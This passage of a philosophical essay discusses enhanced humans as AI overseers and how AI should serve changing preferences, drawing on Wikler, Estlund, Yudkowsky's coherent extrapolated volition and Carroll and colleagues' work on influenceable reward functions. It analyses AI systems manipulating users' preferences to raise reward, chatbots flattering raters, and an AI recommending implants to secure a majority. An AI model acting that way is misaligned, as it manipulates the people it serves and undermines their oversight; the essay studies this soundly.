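His reply is convincing about judgment but less so about motivation. Greater intelligence might help Ana predict exactly how a blackout would affect an elderly neighbor, but it might not make her care more about him. Benson-Tilsen's definition leaves out kindness, so if the residents also wanted her to become kinder, they would be asking for a motivational module. They would then have to ask whether she had become kinder or only more certain of her own kindness.

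### Whether greater ability gives a right to decide

Even if Ana became wiser and kept all her old values, that would not settle whether she could decide for everyone else. The philosopher Daniel Wikler discusses this question in his chapter "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement". Bostrom and Savulescu summarize the chapter in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the same volume.

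Many societies prevent some people with severe cognitive impairments from voting, signing contracts or living where they please, and most people accept at least some of these limits. Wikler asks whether a large group of enhanced people could restrict the rest of us for the same reasons, if they surpassed us by as much as we surpass those we restrict. He tentatively concludes that they could, and that in some circumstances they might even have a duty to.

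Wikler considers two accounts of competence. On a relativistic account, competence depends on how a person compares with others, so unenhanced people could become incompetent just because others had improved. On a threshold account, a person is competent if she has enough ability to manage her life, regardless of how able others are. Unenhanced people could still fall below the threshold if the enhanced built a society in which they could no longer manage. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Human Enhancement* reports Wikler's conclusion that neither account gives the unenhanced a secure right to run their own lives. Insisting on such a right might even be unfair to the enhanced, who would bear the burden.

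David Estlund's *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) offers a reply, although he did not write it as one. It argues that a gap in competence is probably not enough to justify interference. Parents may overrule a small child because the child falls below a threshold of competence and the parents can prevent serious mistakes. But nobody, however intelligent, may take over a reasonably competent adult's decisions, such as how to manage her money, just because they would make even better ones.

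Wikler could answer that her new neighbors might make money too complicated for her to manage. But it would be strange if people could acquire authority over others by making life too hard for them. A bank that writes incomprehensible contracts does not gain the right to run its customers' finances. If the enhanced want more complicated institutions, they could keep simpler ones available too. This would burden them, and Wikler is right that fairness to them matters. But they could settle how much of that burden they should bear without taking away anyone's right to decide.

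Estlund's reply protects people's private lives better than their share in political power. Voters help govern other people, so Estlund thinks their claim to be free of interference is weaker. Societies already deny children the vote, partly because children lack competence. Estlund therefore thinks defenders of democracy need to explain why the competence threshold for voting should not be much higher, though he does not say they can't.

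One possible explanation is a right against what Estlund calls asymmetrical subjection, in which some people have a legal power over others who don't have the same power over them. In a democracy, Ana and her friend can each help make laws that bind the other. If she alone controlled an AI that ran the region, he would be subject to her decisions but she would not be subject to his. Estlund allows that a large enough gap in competence might override this right, so the residents' objection is strong but not absolute.

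Estlund had given another reason for equality in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), which responded to the suggestion that economists should have extra votes because they know more about policy. He called it a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge because she knows best. Reasonable citizens could doubt that the experts' decisions would be better, and a government owes them a justification they can accept. The residents might have similar doubts about Ana, particularly if they could not follow her reasoning. If they could all see that she was right about AI, they would have good reason to appoint her, but her authority would come from the appointment rather than from her intelligence.

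Some proposals do not allow for an appointment. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes that a few enhanced people carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive intervention that would give humanity time to think about its future without being destroyed by AI. According to the post, they would ideally interfere with human culture as little as possible, but everyone else would have to trust them to be good. They might be competent to carry out the act, and in an emergency their competence could justify stopping a dangerous machine, but it would not give them standing to decide what should happen afterwards.

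The longer the enhanced stayed in charge, the harder it might be to remove them. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, considers the possibility that people with far greater abilities could permissibly create political institutions too complex for the rest of us to take part in. He also suggests that they might become too different to empathize with the unenhanced. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, examines how an enhanced elite and an underclass of ordinary people could emerge even in a decent liberal democracy. He draws on research about social distrust, cognitive biases and resistance to knowledge. These tendencies might lead the residents to reject Ana's advice when she was right, as well as accept it when she was wrong.

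They could reduce both risks by setting limits on her job before the treatment. They might let her stop the AI at once if she thought it dangerous, but require their consent before she expanded its powers, since an unnecessary delay is usually easier to recover from than a disaster. They could appoint a second augmented overseer, trained by different people, to challenge her reports. They should also be able to dismiss her without first winning an argument with her, because she might win even when she was wrong.

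## Whose preferences an AI should serve when people change

If Ana's values change while she oversees an AI system, the residents can still hold her to their wishes. But if the system learns its goal from her preferences, that goal changes when they do, so its developers have to decide whether it should follow her current preferences, her future ones, or those of some improved version of her.

### Serving an improved version of people

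Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the third option for humanity as a whole. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agreed. Unlike ideal adviser theories, which describe what is good for one person, this is a plan for directing an AI on everybody's behalf. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point, so extrapolated humanity could vote to replace it.

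These phrases leave it unclear whether the improved person has new senses. Yudkowsky counts having more neurons as part of "thought faster", but only if they straightforwardly extend the thinking people already do. "Knew more" could cover every fact about magnetic fields, but if Lewis was right, Ana could not learn what the fields feel like from facts alone. On this narrow reading, the improved Ana is a brilliant physicist who has never felt a magnetic field. An AI that served her would not impose a strange taste on anyone, but it might miss any value that only a new sense can reveal.

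If the improved Ana gets a magnetic sense, it is hard to say why she should not also get sonar, infrared vision and a thousand other senses. Each combination might leave her with different values, and Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*. He also measures the *distance* of a wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. The more senses the developers add, the greater both become, and the weaker the case that the AI is doing what Ana wants.

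New drives are easier to deal with, because the improved people are the ones "we wished we were". Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the AI would disregard his wish to kill. It would give the improved Ana a love of magnetic patterns only if she would wish for it. The developers would have to ask whether she would wish for it before they added it, since she might well be glad of it once she had it.

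Yudkowsky suggests that wishes we cannot understand should work more as vetoes than as commands. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By this rule, an AI that expected an enhanced Ana to treasure the tram depot could delay the depot's demolition, but it could not send her to the clinic.

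This is a sensible precaution, because people can still demolish a depot later. But the rule needs a limit, because almost any building would probably become precious to people who acquired the right new sense, and the AI can't protect every building. Yudkowsky himself came to worry, while writing, that if every large change required broad agreement, people might be unable to correct mistakes in the original design.

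### The incentive to influence people

An AI that learns from people also changes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of AI decision-making, each action moves the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores every step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score of an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ.

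In their main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. No policy is best by both his earlier and his later preferences, so somebody has to choose which the AI should serve.

Ana's case works in the same way. Suppose an AI assistant helps plan the next ten years of her life, and she would follow its advice if it recommended the pleasure implant. She now rates a year without the implant at 6 and a year with it at 3. After the operation, she would be easy to satisfy, because a trip to the depot would delight her. She would then rate a year with the implant at 9 and a year without it at 1. We will count the first year, which includes the surgery, by her old preferences. If the developers train the assistant to maximize the sum of her ratings at the time she gives them,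 the totals are:

Recommend the implant: 3 + (9 × 9) = 84

Do nothing: 10 × 6 = 60

So the assistant recommends the implant. Nobody programmed it to manipulate Ana, but making her easier to please scores better than pleasing her as she is. Over one year, doing nothing would score 6 and the implant 3. The two options tie over two years, and the implant scores higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one set of preferences to another but can't change back. If the average long-run score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by causing the change.

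They compare eight objectives that developers might choose. The table applies them to Ana, assuming she would not have got the implant without the assistant.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Implant | No implant | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's at each moment | 84 | 60 | Get it |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | 90 | 60 | Get it |
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start | 30 | 60 | None |
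| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | 30 | 60 | None |
| Constrained real-time | Ana's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Ruled out | 60 | None |
| Myopic | Ana's now, for this year only | 3 | 6 | None |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Ana the developers think is right | 30 or 90 | 60 or 10 | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ana's, each with a veto | Ruled out | Allowed | None |

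Most of these objectives leave Ana alone, but each can go wrong in other cases. If she already had the implant when the assistant learned her preferences, an assistant following the initial-reward objective would keep her devoted to magnetic patterns even if she later lost interest. Following that objective can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

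The next two objectives don't aim to help people become better than they would have been on their own. The constrained version might even stop an assistant from suggesting jazz to someone who would learn to love it. A myopic system overlooks slow harms, such as the damage clickbait does to people's trust in the site that shows it. The privileged objective works if the developers pick the right version of Ana, but which version is right was the original question. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective.

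ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. It would permit the compass implant if the device only helped Ana find her way home, because both the unenhanced and the enhanced Ana would welcome that. But it would block almost any change in what she ultimately cares about, including a good one. *Constructive Alignment* objects that such a cautious system would often do nothing.

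A cleverer formula might not help, because the same ratings can fit both good and bad influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome if we change the story but keep the numbers. If the clinic offered a treatment for depression and Ana were too despondent to want it, her ratings might be the same, but most people would want the assistant to recommend it.

The problem affects existing systems. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommendation algorithms on clicks to optimizing the real-time objective. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to optimizing the final-reward objective, which could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

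*Constructive Alignment* would accept that AI influences people and limit how it does so. One limit is on how much conflict the influence creates between what a person wants right now, her goals, her sense of who she is and her deepest values. If the pleasure implant made Ana crave the depot while she still wanted to be a good friend, it might exceed this limit. But a more thorough implant that also removed her concern for her friend would cause less conflict, so the limit protects her only if her deeper values stay the same.

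### Problems with present preferences

Developers could try to avoid the problem of changing preferences by fixing the AI's goal to what people want today. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that those preferences deserve such authority. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If those Americans had permanently fixed an AI's values, it might still be enforcing their prejudices.

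Dale and Saad also examine evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose you learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection worked like that pill. It gave our ancestors whatever values helped them reproduce, so our holding those values is poor evidence that they are right. If so, the contamination problem affects the unenhanced Ana too, because evolution would have made her approve of many of her drives whether or not they were good.

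These arguments are very controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge. If evolution discredited all our values, we would have nothing left to correct them with, and no reason to prefer the enhanced Ana's values either. Narrower versions seem more useful, such as those that target our wish for revenge or our bias toward our own species. An AI could give these preferences less weight without abandoning the rest.

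Dale and Saad note that developers could instead aim at a moral standard, such as whatever the true moral theory endorses, but such a standard is much harder to measure than a preference. They also think the right target may depend on how much power the AI has. A personal assistant might reasonably follow one person's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not.

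A computer model illustrates another cost of holding on to old preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose values gradually adapt to changing conditions. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a running average of her past values and pulls her back toward it. If conditions change at a steady speed v, her values eventually trail behind the ones that would suit her best by

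lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With the usual settings of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, 0.08 if α is 0.1, and 0.24 if α is 0.5. If α is 0.5 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.08. The person may not notice that she has fallen behind, because she and her assistant agree, so she goes on trusting it.

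The model is based on the assumption that conditions determine which values are best, so falling behind changing conditions is a failure by definition. That may be reasonable for norms about work or public health, but it is less clear what conditions would make a love of magnetic patterns up to date.

### Problems with following every change

An assistant that updated instantly would create the opposite problem, because it would never resist any change. In the past, cultures changed a great deal, but each generation was born with much the same drives, including hunger, affection and a sense of fairness, and these limited how far values could shift. If people could edit those drives with implants, drugs or changes to their genes, this limit would disappear. Genetic changes would also pass to children, who would have no memory of wanting anything else.

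An AI that served people's current preferences could speed up the process by helping them make the changes they wanted, learning what they wanted next, and helping with that too. People might approve each change without having approved the overall result, as with Ana's ten upgrades.

The AI could try not to influence how people's values change, but once people depend on AI for their work, medicine and news, it may be impossible to say how their values would have developed without it. Several of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare require knowing this. A very capable AI might foresee how people's values would change, but to prevent the changes it would have to favor the wishes of an earlier generation over those of the people it serves.

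Developers might do better to make only a few protections permanent, such as a ban on altering anyone's drives without consent and a right to have the alteration reversed. This still gives present values some authority over the future, but much less than making everything people now want permanent. Consent could not protect children whose genes had been edited by their parents, so society would need separate rules for them.

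Better statistics would help with only some kinds of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests weighting people's answers differently when their preferences have changed for legitimate reasons, and using noise-tolerant methods when the answers vary at random. Neither method fits the pleasure implant, because its effect is not random but does not come from careful thought either.

### Norms instead of preferences

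Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those values sometimes change without the person learning anything. The person's later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI has no obvious reason to favor either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system meet the standards appropriate to its role.

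One proposal for a personal AI assistant starts from what makes a human assistant good. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. The assistant could find implant recipients who resembled Ana, including some who had the device removed. It would warn her that the implant might change her standards and leave the decision to her. If developers judged the assistant by how well it helped her choose, instead of by her satisfaction over the next ten years, it would gain nothing by making her easier to please.

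Somebody would still have to decide what counts as manipulation, but outsiders could check for hidden risks without feeling magnetism themselves, as they could with the clinic's upgrades.

When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards. They doubt that any AI developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially, and they expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Groups can run their own systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else. If people cannot reach an agreement, developers could use the rules those people would hypothetically accept. Those rules are harder to work out when one group cares about something another can't perceive.

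### Representing enhanced and unenhanced people

Suppose Ana's region has 1,000 households, and in 100 of them someone has a pleasure implant. An AI has to decide whether to spend an extra $90,000 a year to route a power line around the tram depot.

The AI could add up everyone's gains and losses. If the detour gives each of the 100 enhanced households a gain of 30 units and each of the other 900 a loss of 2, the total is (100 × 30) − (900 × 2) = 1,200, so the AI builds it. But if the enhanced households' units are half as large, the total is 1,500 − 1,800 = −300, and it doesn't. The weighted sum had the same problem of scale with two selves. Adding up intensities would also favor whichever group had the strongest implants. Yudkowsky would let a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity counter a weak and muddled one of 60%, so his proposal might have the same weakness.

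If the residents voted instead, the enhanced households would lose by 900 to 100, however much the depot meant to them. If implants later spread to 600 households, the other 400 would have to pay for something they could not perceive. Yudkowsky admits that under his proposal, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he does not trust programmers to choose the rights. He would rely on a "Last Judge", a person who could inspect the predicted outcome and shut the system down before that outcome took effect.

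Another option is to give wiser people more votes. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea, which he thinks "smacks of disenfranchisement". If even the wisest people are not wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate what they would want if they were wiser, and he asks why it should not do that for everyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two methods that seem more promising. One is a limited veto, such as letting copyright holders block the use of their work even when most people would enjoy the result. The other is to give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. In Ana's region, unenhanced people could be able to veto changes that would make essential services unusable without an implant. Enhanced people could have the right to delay the destruction of a magnetic pattern that nobody could rebuild, and a larger say in what counts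 as harmful magnetic noise near their homes.

Such protections may matter even if everyone has a personal assistant. In one simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, a person and her assistant roughly kept up with the values that suited society as a whole but drifted away from those that suited her own community, and the assistant then kept her values where they had drifted.

The enhanced households could also offer to pay for the detour themselves, at $900 a year each. The others would then be no worse off, and nobody would have to compare one group's delight with the other's electricity bills. Asking the enhanced households to pay would be unfair if the line caused them pain, since people should not have to pay to avoid being hurt. It would also favor rich enthusiasts over poor ones.

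Under any of these arrangements, the AI might be able to change the people whose wishes it counts. If it needed a majority for the detour, it could recommend implants to 401 more households. The residents could reduce this risk by keeping the system that plans power lines separate from any that gives medical advice. They could also settle each question by the preferences people had when it first came up, and set a date to reconsider it so that any later changes in their values would count.
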